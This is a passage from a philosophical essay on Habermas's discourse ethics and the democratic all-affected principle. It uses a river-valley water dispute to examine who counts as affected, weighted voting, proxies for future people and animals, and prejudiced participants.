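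Habermas also expects participants to reconsider how they describe themselves and one another. The farmers may have to stop thinking of fishing as merely a business, and the fishing families may learn that the orchards mean more than income to the people who planted them. In Kitcher's conversation, people change what they want when they learn what others want. Habermas's participants can also argue about whether someone has understood her own interests correctly. This is useful, but it could easily become patronising if the farmers began telling the fishing families what they really needed.

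Finally, everyone must be able to accept these effects *freely* and *jointly*. People who agree under threat or out of fear do not accept them freely. "Jointly" means that they reach the conclusion together, for reasons they all recognise as good. The rule fails this condition if the farmers accept it because it saves their trees while the fishing families accept it because they are tired of arguing.

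A dispute about 13 or 14 per cent may not be suitable for (U). In a footnote, Habermas says that discourse can settle a matter only if it involves interests everyone could share, and that people with purely particular interests have to compromise. The valley's residents might all recognise an interest in not losing their livelihoods to a single bad year. They could then agree in discourse that farms and fishery must share a shortage, and bargain over the exact figure. Habermas adds that a fair compromise needs a morally justified procedure, so the bargaining must not reward threats. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also means that (U) will often settle only the framework and leave the disputed figure to negotiation.

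He also separates moral questions from what he came to call ethical questions, which are about what sort of life is good for a particular group. Whether the valley should try to remain a fishing community is an ethical question. Moral questions are about what is equally good for everyone, and they take priority. Several critics, including Benhabib and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, deny that he can separate the two. They have a point, because participants who have to consider how the dry-year rule affects each person's value orientations will need to discuss what the river means to the families who live by it.

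### From rules of argument to a moral principle

Habermas originally planned to justify (U) by deriving it from two premises, the rules of discourse and an idea of what it means to justify a norm. In a short later sketch of the argument, he says that people who argue seriously have to assume that no one with something relevant to say is excluded, that all have an equal chance to contribute, that everyone means what they say, and that no one is under pressure.

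Habermas argues that if everyone affected can speak and object, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can influence the outcome. If nobody lies or uses force, only reasons can decide whether the participants accept a norm. Since they all seek agreement, they will accept it together or not at all. Justifying a norm means giving others convincing reasons for it. For a norm to be justified, therefore, everyone would have to be able to freely and jointly accept its effects on each person, which is the requirement (U) states.

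The argument is weakest where it moves from an equal chance to speak to equal weight for everyone's interests. Suppose the whole valley meets, including the seasonal workers, and nobody is silenced, deceived or threatened. All of them, downstream families included, sincerely believe that upstream land is sacred and that its owners should come first in a drought. They could agree on a rule that puts those owners first, even though it does not give everyone's interests equal weight. The rules of argument allow a fishing family to object, but they do not guarantee that it will, or that the others will find the objection convincing.

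A stronger second premise would close the gap, but only by assuming (U). If justifying a norm *means* showing that it is equally good for everyone, the premise already contains (U). In a 1988 footnote, Habermas admitted that his first published derivation had assumed what it set out to prove (a *petitio principii*), and said that the idea of justification would have to be weaker. With a weaker idea, however, the sacred-land agreement seems to count as justified too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of his critics, and none of his followers except possibly William Rehg, thinks the derivation works.

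Some critics objected that the rules of discourse are themselves moral rules, so Habermas had assumed the morality he meant to derive. Habermas replied that the rules only regulate argument. Letting someone speak in a debate is different from owing her equal treatment in life. This answers the charge of circularity well, but it makes the derivation harder to believe, because the rules of an activity need not apply outside it. The rule that chess players take turns, for example, does not imply that they should share the prize money equally.

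Another question is what the rules can require of people who are not arguing. An orchard owner might argue fairly about the water on Monday and open his sluice on Tuesday. Apel replies, in the essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr published, that anyone who asks whether a norm is binding wants a justified answer rather than a deal, and that only argument can justify an answer. That works against a sceptic who comes to debate, but the orchard owner may not be asking whether the norm is binding. Habermas thinks the owner cannot avoid discourse for ever, because modern societies have no substitute for language as a way of coordinating what people do. This is true of society as a whole, but one farmer can still reason honestly with his family and neighbours while only ever bargaining with people downstream.

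### Doing without the proof

Habermas gradually stopped claiming that (U) follows logically from his premises. In *Communicative Ethics*, he calls it "a proposal arrived at abductively". Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash because nothing else explains it as well. He asks readers to imagine a society whose members once shared a religion or a way of life and no longer do. They still argue about moral questions as if reasons could settle them, and they do not want to fight or merely strike a bargain. They look for a new shared picture of the good life but find none. All they still share is the practice of arguing, so they look there for a standard of fairness. (U) is the rule they would naturally try. They keep it if it proves useful and supports norms that everyone could accept, such as human rights.

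This is more modest and easier to believe, but an inference to the best explanation depends on how that explanation compares with its rivals. Scanlon's test of what people could reasonably reject also supports human rights and makes sense of people who argue about morality. Habermas also imagines a society that has already decided to settle its conflicts by reasoning with everyone. A group that would rather impose its religion on the others would not look for such a rule.

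Habermas also looks to psychology for support. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as a series of stages, from obeying authority to following universal principles. If people do develop this way, (U) looks like the end point of a normal process of learning. But Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's approach undervalued care and responsibility for particular people, which she found characteristic of women's moral thinking. Benhabib raised a similar objection to Habermas. The philosopher Gordon Finlayson has replied that (U) does require participants to take the perspective of particular other people, with their own histories and needs. This is a reasonable defence of (U), but it does not restore Kohlberg's stages as evidence for it.

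Apel thought Habermas had given up too soon on an ultimate justification for the basic principle of discourse ethics. Apel accepted that nobody can prove the principle from something more basic. Every attempt to prove a first principle needs a further premise, and so ends in an infinite regress, a circle or a premise that somebody refuses to defend. But he took the circle in this case as a sign that the principle is unavoidable, because all argument relies on it, including argument against it. One of his examples is a speaker who asserts as true that he need not recognise other possible participants in the argument as having equal rights. In making the assertion, the speaker appeals to the judgement of the people whose equal standing he denies. Apel counted this unavoidability as an ultimate justification, whereas for Habermas the test of performative contradiction only helps to identify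 the rules.

Apel's argument makes the principle hard to refute in debate. It is less clear that a principle must be correct just because people cannot argue without presupposing it. A lawyer addressing a jury has to presuppose that reasons can persuade its members, and she may be wrong. Even if Apel's argument succeeds, it establishes only that participants in an argument have equal rights *as participants*, and the step from there to (U) still has to be justified. Apel himself did not think people could always act on the ideal. Two politicians may both sincerely believe in discourse ethics, but neither can be certain of the other, and each is responsible for people who will suffer if the other side cheats. The leaders of the farm and fishing households would be in a similar position. Apel allowed people in this position to protect their own side, but held that everyone has a duty to narrow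 the gap between real dealings and the ideal over time.

Benhabib, by contrast, admitted that discourse ethics has moral premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she considered (U) redundant and proposed to keep (D) with a "weak justification programme". The programme adds two premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. The first is roughly the idea that everyone capable of speech and action is entitled to take part in the conversation, and the second gives all of them the same rights within it. Nobody would have to derive these premises from the nature of language. In the valley, the fishing families would be entitled to a hearing because people owe one another that kind of respect.

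Benhabib's version will not persuade an orchard owner who denies that he owes the fishing families any respect. Habermas had hoped for an argument that even a moral sceptic would have to accept, and Benhabib gives up that hope. But his derivation never provided such an argument, and her version at least makes clear exactly what the sceptic is rejecting. It also answers Testini's objection to Kitcher, that a procedure built on mutual respect already assumes an equal right to take part, because Benhabib can acknowledge that assumption.

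Without (U), the valley's households lose guidance about what to examine. Respect and reciprocity determine who may speak and how others must treat the speakers, but they do not require the households to examine how a rule would affect each person if people generally followed it. Sensible participants would probably do this anyway. Habermas's clauses would still be useful as a checklist, even if nobody can prove that they follow from the rules of argument.

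### From a norm to a case

Suppose the valley agrees on a rule that the farms may take 14 per cent more water in a dry year. Two summers later the rains fail after a disease has killed most of the young fish, and the survivors need all the water they can get. The households had not discussed this possibility. Were they wrong to accept the rule, or should they only not follow it this year?

Habermas separates justifying a norm from applying it. When people justify a norm, they consider typical cases and leave out most of the detail. They have to put the detail back in a further discussion because, as Habermas writes, "No norm contains within itself the rules for its application." For this he relies on the principle of appropriateness proposed by the legal theorist Klaus Günther. Participants look at all the relevant features of the situation and decide which of their valid norms fits it best.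 In the valley, the dry-year rule might give way this summer to a norm against destroying a species and still be valid for ordinary droughts.

The division helps with a problem that would otherwise make (U) unworkable. Nobody can foresee every situation in which a norm will apply, so if participants had to accept its effects in all of them, they could never finish the discussion. Because (U) covers only the effects they can foresee, they can reach a conclusion with the time and information they have, and deal with unforeseen situations when they arise. Apel lists other concessions that real discussions have to make, including time limits, a restricted agenda, representatives for some of the people concerned, and a chair to keep order. He holds that participants must argue as if the ideal conditions were met, although they know that no actual discussion meets them completely.

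Philosophers who follow Aristotle have long doubted that people apply norms by following further principles. They think it takes practical wisdom, which people learn by growing up in a community and which therefore varies from place to place. Habermas replies that application has impartial principles of its own, such as considering every relevant aspect of a case and keeping means in proportion to ends. An engineer who ignores the dead fish because her cousin owns an orchard violates those principles, but an honest engineer cannot use them to work out how many dead fish outweigh the loss of one orchard.

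A fishing family that accepted a rule after considering its foreseeable effects might reasonably worry about who will decide when the rule applies, since the family will have to live with those decisions. If the farm households dominate them, they could win back much of what they conceded. Günther's principle protects the family only if the discussion of when the rule applies is as open as the discussion that justified it, and the valley's residents may not have time for such a discussion during a drought.

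Even a norm that people have justified and applied correctly may not change what they do. Habermas concedes that moral insight has only "the weak force of epistemic reasons", so someone can see that an argument is sound and still act on another motive. The hope of salvation used to supply a stronger motive, and he knows of no secular equivalent. So he thinks such a morality depends on support from upbringing and institutions, which in the valley might be as simple as a meter on every pump.

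### Is it a European principle?

In 1988, Habermas wrote that the most difficult part of his theory was showing that his principle (U) was more than the prejudice of the "adult, white, well-educated, western male of today". The derivation was meant to show this, because if (U) followed from rules that everyone accepts in arguing, it would not matter where philosophers had first written it down.

When the derivation failed, Habermas relied more on history. He wrote that (U) needs support from a theory of modernisation, which describes how societies lose their shared religious outlook and learn to justify norms by argument. The American philosopher Amy Allen argues that treating modernisation as a process of learning commits Habermas to a story of progress in which modern Europe is more advanced than the societies it colonised. Allen builds on earlier critics, including the Argentine-Mexican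 philosopher Enrique Dussel, who also thinks that Habermas's universalism ends up asserting Europe's superiority.

Habermas answers that people in all cultures argue, at least informally, and that nothing else can serve the same purpose. The !Kung discussions that Kitcher describes were not influenced by European philosophy, so they are decent support for the claim that argument is not a European invention. They do not support (U), because a band can argue freely about its own rules without thinking that the interests of strangers count equally. Habermas appeals once more to the derivation to get from the universal practice of argument to (U).

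A better reply separates the principle from the story about how people arrived at it. If a colonial government imposed a water rule on a conquered valley, the rule would fail (U), because the people living there could not have freely accepted it. They could use the principle against the Europeans who claimed to have discovered it. Allen could still object that the people of the valley had no part in deciding what counts as a good reason or a proper discussion. Habermas's second rule lets them raise that objection too, since anyone may question any assertion, including his own about discourse. But if he wants them to do so as equals, he has to give up the claim that his own society has already learned what they have yet to learn. Benhabib's version can more easily do without that claim, because it rests on respect and reciprocity, which people can defend from within many traditions.

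## Who counts as affected, and how can those who cannot speak be included?

Habermas requires the agreement of everyone a norm might affect, and Kitcher requires the perspectives of everyone with something at stake, so both need a way to decide who these people are. In the river valley, the farm and fishing households obviously count, and the seasonal workers and the town whose wells might turn salty probably do too. It is less clear whether to count a family on another continent that may pay slightly more for fruit after a bad harvest, or a retired teacher in the capital who may be upset to read about dead fish. Political philosophers have argued about cases like these for half a century, mostly with elections in mind. Some of their problems disappear when people are testing a moral norm instead of voting, and others get worse.

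### From Roman law to Whelan's regress

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision is entitled to take part in making it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), the introduction to their collection *Empowering Affected Interests*, trace the principle to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, thinks democratic theorists adopted it because it expresses a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

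The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970, writing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately raised problems with it. City residents may have a lot at stake in the schools and nothing in a zoning decision, so they might get a vote on one and not the other. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the idea as absurd.

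In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan described a problem with deciding democratically who is affected. Suppose the valley's 40 farm households meet and conclude that the dry-year rule affects only people who own land on the river. The 200 fishing households reply that this conclusion affects them, so they should have had a part in reaching it. To settle who may attend that meeting, the valley would need an earlier one, which would raise the same question. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) describes this as a risk of infinite regress. Whelan concluded that every democratic decision depends on an earlier, undemocratic one about who belongs to the group.

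Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the real example of a referendum on Northern Ireland's status, which could be held in Northern Ireland alone or in the whole United Kingdom. An old-style Unionist would want the whole kingdom to vote, and an Irish nationalist would regard that electorate as rigged. Both might be sincere democrats, but they could not settle their dispute with another referendum, because they would also disagree about who should vote in it.

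### Goodin's argument for including everyone

Robert Goodin, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects to stopping the regress by taking existing communities as given. He argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that if democratic principles have no bearing on who belongs, then it was a mistake to demand votes for women or the working class in democracy's name. He prefers the all-affected principle, and worked out its implications in a 2007 article.

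Suppose the valley can afford either a reservoir, which would help only the farms, or a hatchery, which would help only the fishing households. If "affected" means actually changed by the decision, only the farms are affected if the reservoir wins, and only the fishing households if the hatchery wins. Nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the votes had been counted. So the principle has to include everyone whom any option would affect.

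But who is affected also depends on which options somebody chose to put to the vote. The fishing households could be left out of a vote between two reservoirs only because nobody proposed a hatchery, which would have helped them. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision arising from any possible agenda. That extends to people far away, since the money for a reservoir could have paid for a clinic in the next valley or vaccines on another continent. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, makes the same point about a single dollar or an hour of someone's time, since either could always go to some other use. Goodin accepts that an ideal democracy would therefore offer "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

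Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm because, if people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz tests this with a thousand people who have something at stake and a million who do not. Random votes cancel out less neatly than Goodin supposes. If the million vote at random, the gap between the two sides will typically be about a thousand votes, so even a unanimous thousand would lose about one time in six. If the thousand split 600 to 400, the larger side would lose about four times in ten. Goodin would do better to say that people with nothing at stake will not vote. Lagerspetz objects instead that people also vote out of prejudice, or because they dislike how strangers live. If over-inclusion were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without wronging anybody, provided it gave the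 new citizens votes.

Goodin admits that a worldwide electorate is impractical and wants institutions that come as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz replies that the next largest group is not necessarily the next best electorate. If the whole world cannot vote on the dry-year rule, it does not follow that the whole country should, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle provides no boundaries, although people turned to the principle to find out where to draw them.

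In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) seeks a middle way by including everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. A valley council that controls sluices but has no foreign-aid budget could then leave out people on other continents. This is much more sensible, but it relies on somebody having already given the council its powers, and people outside the valley may object to that decision.

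### People a rule binds

Many philosophers prefer a narrower criterion, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say in a decision to everyone who has to obey it. Olympe de Gouges appealed to this principle during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be allowed into the legislature. Nancy Fraser extends it beyond states to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a state may not set those controls alone.

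Goodin replied in 2016 that this criterion also expands. States now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to anyone anywhere, so nearly everyone is subject to the laws of many countries. Miller finds this unconvincing, since an American law that most foreigners have never heard of does not shape their lives. He seems right, but only because he adds a test of how much a law matters to a person, which brings back some of the vagueness of "affected".

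A bigger problem for the valley is that the criterion picks out the wrong people. The dry-year rule governs what farmers may do with their sluices. It requires only that the fishing households leave the sluices alone, and it may have no legal force in the town at the river's mouth. Yet these are the people who lose fish and drinking water. Infants and animals fare even worse under the criterion, because nobody expects them to obey rules.

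### Weighting votes by stakes

Goodin's opponents mostly argue that fewer people should have a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose instead that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. People with nothing at stake would get no power, and people with roughly equal stakes, as in a general election, would get equal votes.

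They also prove a small theorem about votes between any two options, where each voter's weight equals the difference between how well off she would be under one and under the other. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the option with the higher total well-being always wins. This is because the weights on the winning side add up to what its supporters gain, and the weights on the losing side add up to what its supporters forgo.

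Suppose each farm household in the river valley has a well-being of 100 with the dry-year rule and 40 without it, while each fishing household there has 30 with the rule and 40 without it.

| | 40 farm households | 200 fishing households |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being with the rule | 100 each | 30 each |
| Well-being without the rule | 40 each | 40 each |
| Stake | 60 each | 10 each |
| Votes, one per household | 40 for | 200 against |
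| Votes weighted by stakes | 2,400 for | 2,000 against |
| Votes weighted by stakes, with priority to the worse off | 147 for | 169 against |

The households reject the rule by five to one if each has one vote. Weighting the votes reverses the result, and total well-being is higher with the rule (10,000) than without it (9,600). But Brighouse and Fleurbaey also allow the weights to give priority to people who are badly off, so that a loss from 40 to 30 matters more than a loss from 100 to 90. The last row applies this priority by taking the square root of each well-being score before calculating the stakes, and the fishing households win again. Even without any priority, they would win if their loss were 13 points instead of 10.

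So whoever measures the stakes may decide the outcome. Lagerspetz objects that weighted voting assumes people already agree on what the issues are, whose interests they touch, how much, and how to balance them fairly, though these are what they argue about in politics. He also recalls that rich people once used the idea in Swedish and Finnish local elections, where voters had between one and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid, on the theory that public decisions affected large taxpayers most. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice, which could give more votes to the poor. The valley's households would need to agree on that theory before they could count the votes.

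Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed an alternative, discussed in Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* (2020), in which everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses how to spread it over many decisions. No outsider has to measure the stakes, since a fishing family, for example, shows that it cares about the river by using its votes on decisions about the river. But a family with a lot at stake in every decision would still have too few votes.

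Weighting also changes what a single household can block. When everyone has to accept a rule, weights make no difference, because a household that stands to lose 10 points can block it as easily as one that stands to lose 60. In the weighted vote, one fishing household holds only 10 of the 4,400 points, so it cannot block anything. Someone with a small stake may have no power at all. Suppose the growers, the boat owners and the seasonal workers each have a delegate with two votes, the town has a delegate with one, and a proposal needs four of the seven votes. Any two of the larger delegates can pass it, while one of them and the town together have only three votes, so the town's vote can never change a result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the same arithmetic and reply that their principle is a guideline, not an exact formula.

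A veto is also biased, because it favors whatever happens if there is no agreement. At a meeting that needed unanimity to change the rules, the fishing households could block a change to save themselves 10 points each, leaving every farm to lose 60. The ideal conversation avoids this bias because the existing rule needs the farms' acceptance just as the new one needs the fishing households'. Both rules might fail, and then everyone would have to look for a third. Households could still offer the difference between 60 and 10 as a reason in that search, and using it this way doesn't let 200 households with small losses automatically outvote 40 with large ones.

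### Groups with boundaries

Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to help make it. A job applicant has a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks she should sit on the selection committee. Employees of firms bidding for a public contract do not help to award it. Applicants and employees are entitled to have their interests considered fairly, and sometimes to a hearing. Lagerspetz similarly thinks that a significant effect on someone's life normally creates a right to be heard, for instance through consultation or appeal, but not a right to an equal vote.

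Miller then defends groups with fixed boundaries. He wants political equality, by which he means an equal chance to influence decisions, but in any one vote the minority usually has no influence. If the same people decide many things together and their interests overlap, each of them can expect to be on the winning side fairly often. The farms might lose the vote on water but win the votes on roads and schools. Miller also wants solidarity, because people who feel some loyalty to one another will obey decisions they dislike and avoid imposing unbearable ones. If the fishing households outvoted the farms on everything, he would see that as a reason to redraw the boundary.

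The argument explains well why the set of voters should not change from one vote to the next. It is less helpful to the town at the river's mouth, because a valley whose farms and fishing households had learned to compromise could still agree amicably on a rule that ruined the town's wells. Miller could reply that the valley owes the town due consideration, or that decisions about the river belong to a larger unit, but both replies again depend largely on the effects on outsiders.

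Fung and Gray's collection also contains conflicting views. Sean Gray wants influence to depend on relationships of power instead of individual decisions, which would help fishing families who owe the farmers money. Anna Stilz replies that giving outsiders influence can undermine a community that shares values and wants to govern itself by them. She adds that votes may not protect a small minority anyway, citing the Navajo in the United States. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that no single criterion can settle the question, because democracy serves several values. She was living in Britain as a foreigner during the Brexit referendum and could not vote. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she helped to sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, not because the result affected her. Seasonal workers could make the same argument based on their part in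 the valley's harvest.

An electorate that includes exactly the right people can still choose badly. Joseph Carens, who writes about immigration in the same collection, thinks that what a state decides matters more than who decides it. Judging whether the dry-year rule is morally right therefore requires something other than a fair list of voters.

### When there are no votes to share out

Lagerspetz separates Habermas's discourse principle (D) from the all-affected principle. A norm can be acceptable to everyone even if nobody has a right to vote on it, so a philosopher can accept (D) without wanting a world electorate.

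Including everyone is also much less of a problem in an ideal conversation than in a vote, where a million extra voters can swamp a thousand people who have something at stake. Extra participants in the conversation add only their reasons, and someone on another continent who might pay a little more for apricots has only a minor reason to add. Goodin's argument still applies, since the people affected by rejecting the dry-year rule count as much as those affected by adopting it, but a longer list of participants no longer takes power away from anybody.

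Whelan's regress also may not arise, because whether the rule would leave the fishing households with less to catch does not depend on any meeting. They are affected even if every farmer denies it. A milder form of the difficulty remains, because people also disagree about what counts as an interest. The retired teacher in the capital is upset about the fish, and Lagerspetz gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought of his neighbours' homosexual relationships. If both count as affected, and everyone affected must accept a norm, then anyone upset by what a norm permits could veto it. Including everyone causes little trouble only as long as someone can rule out objections of this kind.

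Habermas could say that the fundamentalist's reason will not convince people who do not share his religion. The fundamentalist then cannot win the argument, but he may still reject the outcome, and his value orientations count under (U). So the test has to count his refusal only if he can support it with reasons that others could share. This condition is reasonable, and it makes the result depend mostly on what counts as a good reason rather than on who takes part. It is harder to decide whether a trout's suffering counts as an interest, because the trout cannot offer reasons.

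### Future people

Kitcher includes future people in the conversation, and Habermas's wording could include them too. Goodin points out that democracies should protect affected *interests*, and that voting is only the usual way to do this. When someone cannot vote, a guardian can act for her. A good guardian must know the person's interests and be motivated to pursue them, so the job normally goes to someone close to her.

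Closeness fades quickly over the generations. If a couple in the valley have two children, and each descendant also has two, the couple will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years from now. Each of those descendants will have 1,024 ancestors from the couple's generation. (Goodin puts the figure at 256, which is right for the eighth generation, so the correction strengthens his case.) Nobody can feel a parent's responsibility for a thousand strangers who are also descended from a thousand other people. Goodin therefore gives up on personal guardians for the distant future. He wants legislators to set out duties to future people, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to complain when the state breaks them. He adds that a majority has no democratic right to ignore those duties.

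Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, denies that present decisions can affect people several generations away, so leaving them out would not violate the all-affected principle. This sounds absurd, but it is related to a serious puzzle that philosophers call the non-identity problem. A water rule changes which farms survive, who moves away and who meets whom, so after a century or two the valley's inhabitants will be different individuals from those who would have lived there under another rule. Someone born beside a dead river in 2250 cannot complain that she would have been better off if the valley's residents had protected it, because she would never have existed.

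The puzzle makes it hard to speak on her behalf. In a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Arrhenius imagines that each possible future person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for her. Suppose that existing can be better for someone than never existing, and that angels have votes in proportion to their charges' stakes. If one policy would lead to a valley of 1,000 people with a well-being of 10 each, and another to a valley of 2,000 different people with 6 each, the angels would cast 10,000 votes for the first and 12,000 for the second. A third policy, leading to 20,000 people whose lives are barely worth living at 1 each, would beat both with 20,000 votes. Arrhenius shows that some versions of the all-affected principle lead in this way to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the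 largest sum of well-being.

A test that requires everyone's acceptance leads to a different absurdity. If possible people have a veto, every norm will fail, because each one prevents some possible person from being born, and that person would veto it. If only the people who would actually exist under a norm have a say, those living in 2250 may have to accept a norm that ruins their river because they would not exist without it.

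The best solution is to speak for whoever will live in the valley in 2250, without asking which individuals they will be. They will need clean water, and a rule that deprives them of it gives them a reason to object. A spokesman can present that reason to the current households without knowing who the future residents are or comparing their lives with never existing. This approach treats the future resident less as a voter with interests of her own and more as the holder of a position, and the farmers would have to justify the rule to anyone who might occupy that position.

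### Infants and animals

Infants are the easiest case because they already exist, someone knows them well, and most will eventually be able to say what they think. A proxy can ask what a child will be able to accept when she grows up. But parents are not always the right proxies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey trust them with a child's short-term interests but would let the whole electorate share responsibility for her long-term political interests. In the valley, a farmer might sincerely argue that his daughter needs the orchard, when as an adult she would prefer a living river. Goodin suspects that grandparents would make more disinterested guardians than parents.

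Brighouse and Fleurbaey want everyone's interests to be represented effectively in proportion to their stakes, with people representing themselves wherever they can. They hold that people with cognitive disabilities need a trustee if they cannot assess their own interests, but that existing rules exclude many others with such disabilities too readily. A trustee takes over only the share of power that the person cannot use. In a single sentence, they mention that animals might also need trustees.

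The conversational test fits animals badly. Habermas's rules of discourse admit anyone able to speak and act. An unborn person could have taken part if she had lived earlier, and an infant could take part if she were older. But a trout that understood the dry-year rule and weighed the reasons for it would no longer be a trout, so it is hard to say what the trout's accepting the rule would mean. Its trustee can only report its interests, for example that it needs cold water with enough oxygen and suffers without it.

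If that trustee has the same standing as everyone else, she would almost certainly have to go beyond the dry-year rule. No honest representative of the fish could accept a norm that lets the fishing households catch and kill them, so fishing would fail the test. Some people will welcome this result, but those who don't have to say that a fish's interests count for less than a person's, or that a trustee may give evidence but may not refuse. Either way, they must settle how much an animal matters before the conversation begins, or let the humans in the conversation settle it among themselves. Leaving it to the humans looks uncomfortably like the slave owners' meeting, although the enslaved people excluded from that meeting could have spoken.

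Artificial intelligence may present the reverse problem. In another chapter of Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask whether an AI system could belong to a democratic electorate. They require it to be both an agent and a being for whom things can go well or badly, and they are uncertain whether any system will ever qualify. A system that argued fluently would meet Habermas's condition of being able to speak, but if nothing could go well or badly for it, it would have no interests for the other participants to consider.

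### Proxies nobody can correct

Lagerspetz objects that speaking for the unborn is not a form of participation. Representatives normally get their authority from the people they represent, and an unborn person cannot appoint anyone. In his view, a representative of future generations is only a device that may improve the moral quality of a decision. This is a strong objection to giving such representatives votes, but a weaker one to a test of moral norms, because anyone who applies the test is trying to improve the moral quality of the decision.

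The lack of correction is more serious. If a farmer tells a meeting that the fishing families mainly want compensation, a member of those families can say that he is wrong, but the residents of 2250 cannot correct anyone who speaks for them. Their spokesman may assume that they will want what he wants, or exaggerate their needs because he dislikes orchards, and his listeners cannot easily tell whether he has done so. Two spokesmen may make opposite claims with equal confidence. Stake-weighting would magnify their mistakes because it gives them power in proportion to the number of people they speak for, so a mistaken spokesman for a thousand years of future residents could outvote everyone alive.

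Parties who cannot speak for themselves differ in how and when they can reveal the mistakes of those who speak for them. A child can grow up and tell her parents that they misjudged her, perhaps in time to change the rule. Fish can reveal some mistakes through their behaviour, as when they stop breeding after a trustee has said they can tolerate 14 per cent less water. This shows what harms them, but not how much that harm should count against the loss of an orchard. Distant generations can point out mistakes only after the people who spoke for them have died.

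The valley could still take precautions. It could appoint several proxies with different backgrounds, let them challenge one another, and require each to say what evidence would change her mind. It should trust a proxy more about needs that almost everyone will have, such as drinkable water, than about the tastes or ambitions of people 300 years away. Goodin insists that each generation must be free to make its own laws. This suggests that the valley has good reason to demand much stronger arguments for rules whose effects nobody will be able to undo. Future residents could repeal a bad limit on water, for example, but could not bring back an extinct species of fish.

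## What if the parties are prejudiced, resigned or divided?

Even if the river valley listed everyone its rules affect, and found honest spokesmen for the children and the unborn, some people on the list would despise others. Some would have lived with an unfair custom for so long that they no longer minded it, and others would be decent and well informed but still unable to agree. All three groups pose a problem for a test that requires everyone's acceptance.

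A new proposal, the equal-ration rule, would in a dry year give the seasonal workers the same ration of drinking water as residents. One orchard owner rejects it. He knows how thirsty the workers get, and nobody has lied to him or threatened him, but he thinks people like them should make do with less. If the test requires only accurate information and free discussion, his refusal means the rule fails.

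The natural remedy is to ask more of the participants. Kitcher's condition of mutual engagement requires each of them to give some priority to what the others want. An orchard owner who did that would have to take the workers' thirst seriously, so the rule would probably pass. But he could complain that the test was rigged, because it assumed that the workers' wants deserved some weight, which he had denied. Every version of the ideal conversation faces this dilemma. A bigot can block a just norm if the conditions are weak, but strong conditions build sympathy and equality into the procedure, which then seems to assume the morality it should be testing.

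### Asking too little

A defender of weak conditions can point out that prejudice usually depends on factual mistakes. Benedict Lane, in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, mentions the beliefs that Africans were too lazy to work freely and that women were not intelligent enough to be educated. Such beliefs can be self-confirming, since women whom no college admits have little chance to show what they could learn there. Lane thinks requiring full information would deal with these beliefs. It probably would, and it would work against most bigots, since they tend to offer reasons, but not against the orchard owner, who has made no factual mistake.

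The workers could also refuse the present custom, which gives them less water, so the orchard owner could not use the test to justify it. Neither rule would pass. That is better than endorsing the custom, but a moral test is not much use if it cannot settle whether thirsty people should get water.

Habermas would ask the orchard owner for a reason that others could accept, and "people like them should make do with less" gives the workers no reason. This answers the owner only if the workers are among the people he has to convince. Habermas thinks that anyone who makes a moral claim has already accepted a duty to answer every objector. If Habermas is wrong, his requirement is also a strong condition, and the owner can object to it as he objected to mutual engagement.

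### Assuming too much

Strong conditions leave more questions open than the orchard owner's complaint suggests. People in the valley who agree to care about everyone still do not know whether the farms should get 14 or 17 per cent more water, or whether to build a reservoir. They can use the conversation to test proposals about both without begging the question, but they cannot use it to test whether the workers matter, because its conditions already assume that they do. Benhabib accepted this limit when she added respect and reciprocity as moral premises.

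Buchanan charged Kitcher with building a moral ideal of equal concern into his account of how ethics began. Kitcher replied that the first people to make rules had no prior commitment to equal concern, only a practical problem. They needed one another, but they kept ignoring one another's wants, and their groups were repeatedly in danger of falling apart. He thinks it was a fact about life in the Old Stone Age that nobody could solve this problem without attending to every member of the band.

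This may well be true of a band of 80 people, but it gives people a reason to attend only to those they need. The orchard owner needs pickers at harvest, but he can replace any one of them and manage without their goodwill. Slave societies lasted for centuries while ignoring most of what slaves wanted. Kitcher also appeals to the fact that people now affect strangers far away, but this gives people more chances to harm strangers without making them need those strangers.

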